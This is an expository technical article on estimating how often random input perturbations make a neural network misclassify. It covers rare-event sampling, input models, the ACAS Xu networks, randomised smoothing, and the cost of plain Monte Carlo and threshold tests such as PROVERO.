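# Estimating how often random perturbations fool a classifier: rare-event sampling for local robustness

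## The quantity being estimated

A neural network that classifies an image correctly may give a different answer when the image changes slightly. Local robustness is the degree to which the network's answer stays the same under such changes around one particular input. One measure of it is how often random perturbations of the input change the answer. For a well-trained network, this frequency can be one in a million or one in a trillion, which is too low to measure by trying random inputs and counting the failures. Researchers have therefore borrowed from rare-event simulation, statistical methods that physicists and reliability engineers developed for very small probabilities.

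Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely visible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that maximised the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the name "adversarial examples" for inputs made with such deliberately chosen small perturbations. A successful search proves that a misclassified input exists near the original, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the neighbourhood, whether a tenth or a trillionth, is misclassified.

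*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar, 2018; ICLR 2019) turned that second question into an estimation problem. It measures robustness by the probability of failure under random inputs, and estimates that probability with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still starts from the same definitions of the score and the integral.

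### The score and the region

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one number for each class. These outputs, z_1(x), z_2(x) and so on, are called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. A final softmax step usually converts the logits to probabilities without changing their order. For images in MNIST, a standard test dataset of handwritten digits, n is 784, one number per pixel.

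Take a clean input x₀ and let c be the class that the network predicts for it. The score of any other input x is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [ z_i(x) − z_c(x) ].

When the score s is negative, class c has the highest output, and the size of the score is its lead over the next class. When s is zero or above, another class ties or exceeds c, which counts as a misclassification. The probability of failure depends only on the sign of s, so any increasing rescaling that keeps zero at zero leaves it unchanged. The algorithms can also use the score's value to guide sampling toward failures, since an input with a score of −0.1 is closer to failing than one with a score of −5.

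Papers differ on two small points in this definition. Zhang and colleagues compare against the true label, while Webb and colleagues use the class predicted for x₀. The two agree whenever the network classifies x₀ correctly. Some authors count only scores strictly above zero as failures, which makes no difference unless a score of exactly zero has positive probability.

The neighbourhood of x₀ is normally a ball of some radius ε, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. In the maximum norm, the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε, and every pixel may move by up to ε at once. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and it limits the total size of the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats both the norm and the radius as part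 of the robustness specification. The choice of norm matters greatly in high dimension. The corners of the MNIST box lie at Euclidean distance ε√784 = 28ε from its centre, and a typical random point of the box is about 16ε away. A Euclidean ball of radius ε therefore fills only a tiny fraction of the box, and results at ε = 0.1 in the two norms are barely comparable.

### The violation probability

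The remaining ingredient is the input model, the probability distribution from which the perturbed inputs come. Write π(x) for its density. The violation probability is

p = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} π(x) dx, with X drawn from π,

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The integral simply adds up the probability of every input that the network gets wrong. Other names for p are in circulation. Zhang and colleagues call it "probabilistic vulnerability" and give the name "probabilistic robustness" to 1 − p.

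The most common input model is the uniform one, which treats every point of the ball B around x₀ as equally likely. Its density is 1/vol(B) inside the ball and zero outside. Putting that into the integral gives

p = vol{ x in B : s(x) ≥ 0 } / vol(B),

so p is the share of the ball's volume that the network misclassifies. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use the same identity the other way round: the volume of the set of adversarial examples is p times the volume of the ball. The share is the more useful figure of the two. An MNIST box with ε = 0.15 has sides of 0.3 and therefore a volume of 0.3 to the power 784, or about 10⁻⁴¹⁰, and no absolute volume on that scale means anything to a reader.

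Even "uniform on a box" is ambiguous, because the box can extend past the legal pixel range. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and most of an MNIST image is black background at exactly 0, so half of the interval around each background pixel lies outside that range. Webb and colleagues describe ε = 1 as a ball that fills the whole input space, which implies a box that stops at the edges of the pixel range. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, add noise that is uniform on [−ε, ε] in every coordinate, and their formula has no such cut-off. The same network will generally have a different p under these two input models. A third option is to draw from the full box and then clip illegal values to 0 or 1, but the result isn't uniform because clipping concentrates probability at those two values.

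The violation probability depends on both the network and the input model, and the input model is an assumption. Sometimes physics supports that assumption. Tit and colleagues, for example, mention the extra sensor noise when a camera raises its sensitivity at night. But usually there is much less evidence for it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) objects that existing formulations fix the perturbation distribution in advance, although practitioners rarely know the true one. The objection is fair, and a more accurate estimator doesn't answer it, because the estimator can only compute p correctly for the distribution the user has chosen.

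### Beyond images: ACAS Xu

The integral is not specific to images. An estimator must be able to draw inputs from the input model and score them. Scoring an input normally takes one forward run of the network, known as a "call", which is the usual unit of computation. The estimator can treat the network as a black box, without access to the weights or assumptions about the architecture. The method applies to any property that can be written as a function that reaches zero exactly when the property fails.

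The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft of a family of collision-avoidance systems. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could send the aircraft toward the intruder and into a near mid-air collision.

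The designers calculated the value of each advisory in advance for millions of possible encounters and stored the results in a table. Even a thinned-out table needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Verification researchers use a version made up of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds.

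*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presents a solver that proves properties of networks, lists ten requirements for these networks that translate easily into scores. The lowest output marks the best advisory, so the sign of each score needs care. Here y_i is the output of advisory i, and y_coc is the output of "clear of conflict".

| Situation | Requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
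| Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less; own speed at least 1,145 feet per second | y_coc is at most 1,500 | y_coc − 1,500 |
| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and closing; own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's at least 960 | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | min over i ≠ coc of [ y_i − y_coc ] |

In the second row's situation, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, so a network that recommends doing nothing has made a serious mistake. The input model can be uniform over the box that the situation describes, once the user has added any missing limits (the first row, for instance, gives no upper limit on distance). The resulting p is not the frequency of bad advisories in flight, because real encounters are not evenly distributed over distances, angles and speeds.

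A second reason for care with ACAS Xu results is that the operational system relies on certified tables, which the networks only approximate, as Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99% of states with a "clear of conflict" advisory, but on only 57 to 70% of states with a turning advisory. Julian and colleagues had reported that their own single network kept 90 to 94% of the turning advisories, so the size of the gap may depend on the network and table being compared. In either case, a violation in these networks does not establish a fault in the operational system. The networks are still a good benchmark for estimators because they are small enough that a solver can often determine independently whether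 any violation exists. Webb and colleagues used ACAS Xu only to illustrate the idea and ran their own low-dimensional tests on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Tit and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, tested all 45 aircraft networks on five properties each.

### Working in Gaussian space

Several of the estimation methods assume that the random input is standard Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Part of the appeal is that the Gaussian has no walls. A method that moves points around inside a box must keep checking whether they have left it, while simple random moves exist that leave the standard Gaussian distribution exactly as it was. A user who wants uniform noise can keep these methods by a change of variables: draw a Gaussian vector G, turn it into an input T(G) with the desired distribution, and score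 that. The new score is s(T(g)), and

p = P( s(T(G)) ≥ 0 ),

which is the same number as before.

For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ the map is just T(g) = x₀ + σg. For the uniform distribution on a box it is

T(g) = x₀ + ε(2Φ(g) − 1), one coordinate at a time,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so that Φ(a) is the probability of a value below a. The formula works because Φ(G) is uniform between 0 and 1 when G is standard normal; doubling it and subtracting 1 stretches it over the interval from −1 to 1. A coordinate g = 0 leaves its pixel alone, g = 1 moves it by 0.68ε, and g = 3 takes it almost to the wall. (The 2021 paper by Tit and colleagues prints Φ⁻¹ in place of Φ, which must be a slip, since Φ⁻¹ accepts only numbers between 0 and 1. Their 2023 paper has the correct formula.)

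For the uniform distribution on a Euclidean ball, Tit and colleagues use a neat trick with two spare coordinates. Draw n + 2 standard Gaussians, divide by the length of the whole vector, and keep the first n:

T(g) = x₀ + ε (g_1, …, g_n) / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ runs over all n + 2 coordinates.

Dividing a Gaussian vector by its length gives a uniform point on the surface of the unit sphere, because the Gaussian density is the same in every direction. Dropping two of that point's coordinates gives a uniform point in the unit ball in the remaining dimensions. This follows because the first n coordinates y of a uniform point on the sphere in N dimensions have density proportional to (1 − ‖y‖²)^((N − n − 2)/2), which is constant when N = n + 2. *A simple algorithm for uniform sampling on the surface of a hypersphere* (2022) uses the same fact in reverse, building a point on a sphere from a point in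 a ball two dimensions lower.

*Circumspheres of sets of n+1 random points in the d-dimensional Euclidean unit ball* (2018) uses a more direct method. It takes a random direction from n Gaussians and multiplies it by U^(1/n), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. With n = 784, half of all draws land in the outermost 0.1% of the radius, so in practice points drawn uniformly from the ball lie very near its surface.

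The change of variables preserves p, but a flat boundary between two classes in pixel space generally becomes curved in Gaussian space. By the chain rule, the box map also multiplies each coordinate of the network's gradient by 2εφ(g), where φ is the standard normal density. This factor is about 90 times smaller at g = 3 than at g = 0, so a method that follows gradients in Gaussian space gets only a weak signal from pixels already near the edge of the box.

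### A case with a known answer

For a real network nobody knows p exactly, which makes it hard to tell a good estimate from a bad one. It helps to have a problem that one can solve by hand. Let X be standard Gaussian in n dimensions, let u be a fixed vector of length 1, and set

s(x) = u·x − τ.

This is the score of a two-class classifier whose logits are 0 for the original class and u·x − τ for the other. Failure means landing on the far side of a flat boundary at distance τ from the origin. The quantity u·X is a weighted sum of independent standard normals whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is itself standard normal, and

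p = P( u·X ≥ τ ) = Φ(−τ).

The answer does not depend on the input dimension. In 2023, Tit and colleagues used this problem to check four estimators at true probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². Inverting Φ gives thresholds of τ = 4.75 for p ≈ 10⁻⁶ and τ = 7.03 for p ≈ 10⁻¹².

This example is much easier than a deep network, whose failures may lie in several separate regions with curved boundaries, so doing well on it is only a minimum test of an estimator. The example also shows how strongly p depends on the input model. If the noise has standard deviation σ instead of 1, then p = Φ(−τ/σ). With τ = 7.03, increasing σ from 1 to 1.48 raises the violation probability of the same classifier from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. An engineer who underestimated the noise by a third would therefore underestimate p by a factor of a million.

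## How the rate differs from worst-case robustness

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes four questions about how a network behaves in a region around an input: whether the region contains a misclassified input, how large the region can grow before it contains one, which input in the region gives the highest loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and how likely a random input from the region is to be misclassified. The violation probability p, or "the rate", is the answer to the fourth question. The other three concern the worst case, and researchers usually group them under "adversarial robustness". A network can have an extremely low rate and still be fooled by a very simple attack.

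### Existence and distance

Attacks and formal verification both address whether a region contains a misclassified input. An attack searches for one, often by following the network's gradient towards higher scores, but it can miss adversarial examples, so a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. A complete verifier can determine whether one exists, but the problem is NP-hard in the number of neurons, and the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast as networks get larger. Tit and colleagues point out that a successful attack doesn't show whether the input it finds is isolated or belongs to a large misclassified set.

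A ball of radius ε around an input contains an adversarial example exactly when r, the distance from the input to its nearest adversarial example, is at most ε. Knowing r is therefore enough to tell whether one exists within any radius, not just a single one. But r doesn't determine how much of the ball the classifier gets wrong.

If p is above zero, an adversarial example exists. The converse is nearly true. If the score is continuous and the input model is uniform, a single input with a score strictly above zero makes p positive, because every input close enough to it also fails. But p may still be extremely small. Suppose a network misclassifies every input in a box whose sides are a tenth as long as the region's. In 784 dimensions, that box takes up 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the region's volume, so random sampling will almost certainly never land in it.

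### A 784-pixel example

A linear classifier shows how far apart attacks and random noise can be. Take an image of 784 pixels, let δ_i be the change to pixel i, and give every pixel the same weight:

s(x₀ + δ) = δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_784 − 392ε.

The region is the box in which each pixel may move by up to ε. An adversary who raises every pixel by ε/2 makes the sum 392ε and reaches the boundary, using half of the permitted change.

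Now let the changes be random, independent and uniform on [−ε, ε]. Their sum has mean zero and must reach 392ε for the classifier to fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded variables exceeds its mean by t or more. The limit is exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²), where a_i and b_i are the ends of each variable's range. Here t is 392ε and each range has length 2ε, so

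p ≤ exp( −2 × 392² / (784 × 4) ) = exp(−98) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

This bound is very loose, and a sharper large-deviation calculation puts p near 10⁻¹⁴¹. The probability is so small because random changes mostly cancel, while the adversary's 784 changes all push the score the same way. The sum of the random changes has a standard deviation of only about 16ε. For 1% of random images to fail, the noise would have to be about 21 times wider than the adversary's change per pixel.

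### The square-root ratio

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, turned this effect into a general result. They compared the distance to the nearest adversarial example with the size of random noise that makes a fixed share of draws fail. For a linear score with weight vector w and uniform noise in a box, the noise must be larger than the adversarial perturbation by a factor of order

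‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂,

the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of w. With n equal weights the factor is √n, its largest possible value, which is 28 for 784 pixels. If w points in a random direction, the factor approaches 0.8√n. Papers usually write d for the number of input coordinates and state the result the other way round: an adversarial perturbation is smaller than a random one by a factor of order 1/√d.

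A classifier that depends on only one pixel is an exception to this rule. Its factor is 1 because no noise from other pixels can cancel the noise in that one, so box noise is about as dangerous as an attack of the same size.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Franceschi and colleagues proved a similar result for any classifier whose decision boundary is roughly flat near the input. They tested it on VGG-19, a large image classifier, with 200 ImageNet photographs. They kept the formula's one constant at the value they had fitted on a linear digit classifier, and the formula still closely predicted how much noise VGG-19 could take before 1.5% of draws failed. This is good evidence about failure rates around one percent, but much weaker evidence about rates near one in a trillion, because those failures may come from parts of the boundary that the test never reached.

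The √n factor also holds only for a fixed failure rate, and high dimension helps much less than √n suggests when that rate must be very low. With Gaussian noise and a flat boundary at distance r, p is again Φ(−r/σ), while the typical length of the noise is σ√n. At a given p, the noise is therefore √n / |Φ⁻¹(p)| times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. For 784 pixels, this ratio is 12 when p is 1% but only 4 when p is 10⁻¹².

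### From a rate to a distance

The same relation can run backwards, from a measured rate to a predicted distance:

r = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the error rate under random noise with the distance to the nearest error on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original, although a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. For real networks, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors on each test image, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples departed from it the most, with errors further away than predicted.

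The formula can be far off for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network misclassified one ImageNet photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, and from that rate the formula predicts an error of that kind at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. Another attack, which allowed any wrong class, found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle rate.

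For any classifier that fails on a share p of noisy images, with p below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a failure. With σ = 0.1, even a network that fails once in a trillion draws (p = 10⁻¹²) has an adversarial example within 0.70 of at least half its noisy inputs. But a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that the nearest failure to x₀ is far away, because a thin region of failures can pass right beside x₀ and add almost nothing to p.

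### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does derive a distance guarantee from a probability, but it changes the classifier to do so. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any network f and define a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise to x many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. Suppose that f chooses its top class with probability q > 1/2 under this noise. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within Euclidean distance

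R = σΦ⁻¹(q).

With q = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.58. The formula for R is the flat-boundary formula with 1 − q as the rate, because a flat boundary is the worst case for g. No other shape makes the top class lose probability faster as the centre of the noise moves.

An error rate of 1% already gives a useful radius, and ordinary sampling easily measures a rate that high. Rare-event methods add little unless the user wants a radius of many σ.

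The guarantee also applies only to g, and f may still have an adversarial example at any distance from x₀. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing as replacing f with a classifier whose boundary is less jagged. g can also fail beyond the radius R. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks smoothed classifiers and grades each adversarial example by the radius around it within which g provably keeps giving the wrong answer.

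### The case for the rate

Webb and colleagues argue for the rate using the example of a network that classifies objects in a self-driving car's path. Such a network is unlikely to be right on every input, and even if it were, it would probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it, and a probability of failure helps with that decision more than a verdict of "not robust". The argument assumes that perfect robustness is unattainable, that some risk is acceptable, and that inputs arise by chance.

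Perfect robustness looks out of reach for ordinary image classifiers. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* reports results for twelve of them under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 16/255. At most 0.02% of the images that the networks had classified correctly stayed correctly classified under attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that tolerating a small proportion of failures eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Small networks, however, often have no failures at all in the region being tested. Of the 500 properties in Webb and colleagues' car-collision benchmark, 328 hold for every input in their regions, and a solver can prove it. Such a proof is stronger than any estimate because it gives p = 0 for every input model on the region. Smoothing also brings some robustness within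 reach on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length below 0.5, although only for the smoothed classifier.

Accepting some risk is normal engineering practice. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, sets tolerable failure rates according to how critical a system is. But these limits apply to whole systems, per hour of operation or per demand, while p is a probability per random perturbation of one input. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so with p = 10⁻⁶ on every frame and independent errors, the network would misread a frame about every nine hours. Whether that is dangerous depends on the rest of the car. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight, and that how to rigorously relate p to system safety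 remains an open research question.

Averaging over inputs causes a further problem because, as Tit and colleagues note, inputs with poor robustness dominate the overall probability of failure. If one image in a thousand has p = 0.1, those images alone contribute 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate. It then makes no practical difference whether p is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹² for all the others, and a precise estimate at one robust image is almost no help in estimating the overall rate.

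The assumption that inputs arise by chance is reasonable for sensor noise, transmission errors, and attackers who only try random noise. It fails for competent attackers, who don't sample at random.

### Attackers and rankings

Webb and colleagues concede this last point, writing that where there is "an explicit and effective adversary", the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Their method may also miss the counterexamples, because it stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a chosen floor. In one of their MNIST experiments the floor was exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The 784-pixel classifier above has a p of about 10⁻¹⁴¹, so even a perfect estimator with that floor would report zero for a network that an attacker can fool using half the allowed perturbation.

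One argument for the rate is that it can still rank networks that all fail verification. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, AutoAttack fooled four CIFAR-10 networks on at least 99.99% of images, so its results barely distinguished them. Their average failure rates under uniform noise differed clearly, at 2.8% for ResNet18, 3.8% for WideResNet50, 5.1% for ResNet50 and 6.6% for VGG16.

The ranking depends on the noise. When the researchers trained a noise distribution to make each network fail, ResNet50 came first with a failure rate of 13.2%, and ResNet18 dropped to third with 23.7%. VGG16 came last both times. The reply therefore holds only for a stated input model, and choosing between ResNet18 and ResNet50 requires knowing which noise the network will be exposed to.

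In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on adversarial examples to improve worst-case robustness usually lowers the rate too, while training to lower the rate leaves models somewhat less resistant to attack. A developer worried about attackers therefore has little reason to start with the rate.

### The choice of input model

The failure rate p depends on how the noise is correlated across pixels, even when the classifier and the box stay the same. The 784-pixel example assumed independent noise in every pixel, which gave a p of 10⁻¹⁴¹. Suppose instead that the whole image brightens or darkens by a single amount drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]. Each pixel has the same uniform distribution as before and every input lies in the same box, but the changes no longer cancel across pixels. The classifier fails whenever the shift is at least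 ε/2, so p is 1/4. If each 4 × 4 block of pixels instead gets its own independent shift, there are 49 independent shifts and p is about 10⁻¹⁰.

For Gaussian noise, Franceschi and colleagues showed that the ratio of random to adversarial perturbation size is of order ‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix, scaled to have trace 1. This ratio is √n when the noise is independent and equally strong in each of the n pixels. It falls to 1 when the noise varies only along w, so high dimension no longer protects the classifier.

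Real disturbances often change pixels together. A change in lighting affects the whole image, and motion blur mixes neighbouring pixels. A very low p under independent uniform noise may therefore show mainly that the changes to individual pixels cancel out. An engineer can treat p as a failure rate in use only if measurements show that the real noise behaves the same way.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* measures the effect on a real network. The learned noise comes from a mixture of Gaussians trained to make a fixed network fail. The method draws the noise at low resolution and then enlarges it smoothly, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together. The table gives average failure rates for ResNet18 on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For these results, the learned noise depends on the image's true class, and the attack is projected gradient descent, which increases the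 loss in small steps while keeping the perturbation inside the box.

| Largest change per pixel | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.29% | 4.43% | 65.09% |
| 8/255 | 0.70% | 13.49% | 93.67% |
| 16/255 | 2.74% | 35.12% | 99.95% |

Within the same box, the learned noise causes 13 to 19 times as many failures as uniform noise. The paper also proves that the rate reaches the worst case if the input model can be any distribution on the region. The most harmful distribution puts all its probability on one adversarial example, so p equals 1 whenever the region contains one.

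The learned figures are not an upper limit on p, although the authors offer them as conservative estimates. In theory, the worst noise that can adapt to each image causes at least as many failures as the worst noise that can't. At 16/255, however, the adaptive noise had a failure rate of 15.8% and the non-adaptive noise 26.8%, so the search didn't find the worst distribution. The figures don't estimate the real rate either, because the noise comes from training against the network and not from measuring a sensor.

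## What plain random sampling costs

The most direct way to estimate p is to draw N independent inputs from the input model, run the network on each one and count the failures. If K of them fail, the estimate is

p̂ = K/N.

This is plain Monte Carlo. It needs no gradients or tuning, and the number of draws needed does not depend on the input dimension. A five-input aircraft network and an ImageNet classifier with the same p need the same N. But when p is small, nearly every call evaluates an input that the network classifies correctly.

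### The error of the estimate

Count each draw as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. This variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N, so p̂ has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000 that comes to 10⁻⁵, which sounds precise but is ten times p itself. The useful figure is the error relative to p:

relative standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

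For small p this is about 1/√(Np), and Np is the expected number of failures. A hundred failures therefore give an error of about 10%, and an error of 1% takes ten thousand. Setting the formula to 0.1 and solving for N gives

N ≈ 100/p.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in powers of ten. If p is about 10^(−r), an error of 10% requires 10^(r+2) samples.

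The 10% is one standard deviation, so about a third of estimates will miss by more than that. To land within 10% of p in 95% of runs, N has to be about 384/p by the usual normal approximation. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, give a condition that doesn't rely on the approximation. The chance of a relative error above e is at most δ if

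N ≥ (1 − p) / (p δ e²).

With e = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 2,000/p draws. Other choices of e and δ change the constant, but N still grows as 1/p.

Finding a single adversarial example takes fewer draws than accurately estimating p, the probability that a random perturbation fools the classifier. The first failure takes 1/p draws to find, on average. The probability that N draws all miss is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np), so there is still a 37% chance of seeing no failures after 1/p draws. That chance falls to 5% after about 3/p draws.

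The table gives running times calculated from these formulas at 3 milliseconds per call. This is the average time that Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) report in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* for large ImageNet classifiers on a Tesla V100 graphics card.

| p | Average wait for one failure (1/p) | 95% chance of at least one failure (3/p) | 10% error (100/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
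| 10⁻³ | 1,000 calls, 3 seconds | 3,000 calls, 9 seconds | 100,000 calls, 5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million calls, 50 minutes | 3 million calls, 2.5 hours | 100 million calls, 3.5 days |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² calls, 95 years | 3 × 10¹² calls, 285 years | 10¹⁴ calls, 9,500 years |

Even a machine a thousand times faster would need nine and a half years for the last entry.

For p = 10⁻⁵, plain random sampling needs 10⁷ calls to the classifier, which take about eight hours for one image at 3 milliseconds each. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, describes this number of calls as prohibitive even for a single image classifier. That is an exaggeration for one image, but a test set of ten thousand images would take nine and a half years.

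### When no draw fails

If the network classifies all of a million random draws correctly, p̂ is zero, and so is the usual estimate of its standard error, which replaces p with p̂ in the formula above. Taken at face value, these results would prove that no failures exist.

A sound conclusion starts from the probability of a clean run. If the true rate is p, all N draws succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. That probability drops below a chosen level α once p exceeds

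1 − α^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/α)/N,

which serves as an upper confidence bound on p. At 95% confidence α is 0.05 and the bound is 3/N. At 99% it is 4.6/N. A million clean draws therefore support the statement that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence.

This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact bound for a proportion. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies randomised smoothing to image-matching software, uses the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on how often the top class is predicted under noise. When all N draws agree, that lower bound is α^(1/N), and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula above.

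The bound shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. As Tit and colleagues point out, sampling can't distinguish a p of exactly zero from one too small to estimate. The 784-pixel classifier with p near 10⁻¹⁴¹ would pass any feasible number of draws.

The 95% confidence means that if p is above 3/N, a clean run happens at most 5% of the time. If a user tests 1,000 images whose true rates are all just above 3/N, about 50 of them will still have clean runs. A bound that holds for all 1,000 at once with 95% confidence needs α = 0.05/1,000, which raises the bound from 3/N to 9.9/N.

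### Asking only whether p exceeds a threshold

Someone deciding whether to deploy a network may only need to know whether p is above some limit. Baluta and colleagues built a tool called PROVERO to answer this. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If p is at most θ, PROVERO answers "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ, and if p is above θ + η, it answers "No" with at least that probability. There is no guarantee for values of p in between.

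The obvious approach is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the result with the threshold θ. This takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws under the bound that Baluta and colleagues use. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 55 million draws, even if the network fails on a third of its inputs and a few dozen draws would be enough to show that p exceeds θ.

PROVERO saves draws by trying easier questions first. Its building block is a test that separates rates below θ₁ from rates above θ₂:

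1. Draw N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ′) inputs.
2. Compute the share that fail.
3. Answer "low" if the share is at or below a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂, and "high" if it is above.

The sample size comes from Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an observed share is likely to stray from its expected value. The cut-off sits where both kinds of error have probability at most δ′. Since N shrinks with the square of the gap between θ₁ and θ₂, wide gaps are cheap to test, and the full procedure begins with them:

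1. Test the interval from 0 to θ. If the answer is "low", stop and report "Yes".
2. Test the interval from θ + η to 1. If the answer is "high", stop and report "No".
3. Halve both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the threshold, and repeat. Skip any interval no wider than η.
4. When both intervals have shrunk to η, test θ against θ + η directly and report the result.

Each test gets an equal share of δ, so the chance of an error anywhere in the sequence stays below δ. In the example above, if p is 0.3, PROVERO returns "No" after 4,246 draws.

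Baluta and colleagues ran it on 33 MNIST networks with up to about 90,000 hidden units and on five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units, always with δ = 0.01. On MNIST, with θ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 10⁻³, it used an average of 80,424 draws per image. The average time for an MNIST image was about 30 seconds. On ImageNet, with both θ and η at 10⁻³, the three networks with reported counts needed about 650,000 draws per image, or 33 minutes at 3 milliseconds per draw. Each draw takes longer when the network is itself random. A network that averages 25 noisy runs for every prediction took about 1,500 seconds per image for only 20,753 draws.

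The paper compares these results with ERAN, a formal verifier. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks, and on MNIST it was inconclusive for more than half the inputs once the perturbation exceeded 0.05 per pixel. PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of cases. It scales better than ERAN, but ERAN tries to prove that the region contains no failures at all, which is harder.

The MNIST test is also less strict than its threshold of 10⁻⁴ suggests. The tolerance is ten times larger than the threshold, so a "Yes" rules out only rates above 0.0011. The median run took 83,121 draws, and that many draws without a failure would have put p below 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ at the same 99% confidence. The Chernoff bounds also require more draws than necessary. Exact binomial probabilities show that a single batch of 11,000 draws, with "No" for five or more failures, meets both of PROVERO's guarantees at these settings.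 PROVERO's advantage is in easy cases, where p is far above the threshold and it can stop early.

A better test can't remove the growth in cost as the threshold falls. Consider a network with p = 0 and another with p just above θ + η. Until a failure appears, their results are identical. To answer "Yes" for the first and keep the risk of a wrong "Yes" for the second below δ, any test that uses only the pass-or-fail results of independent draws needs about

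ln(1/δ) / (θ + η)

of them. If the tolerance shrinks in step with the threshold, the cost grows as 1/θ. For θ + η = 10⁻¹² and δ = 0.01 it is 4.6 trillion draws. Tit and colleagues make this objection to PROVERO, and their own test, built on splitting, needs a number of calls that grows only with the logarithm of 1/θ.

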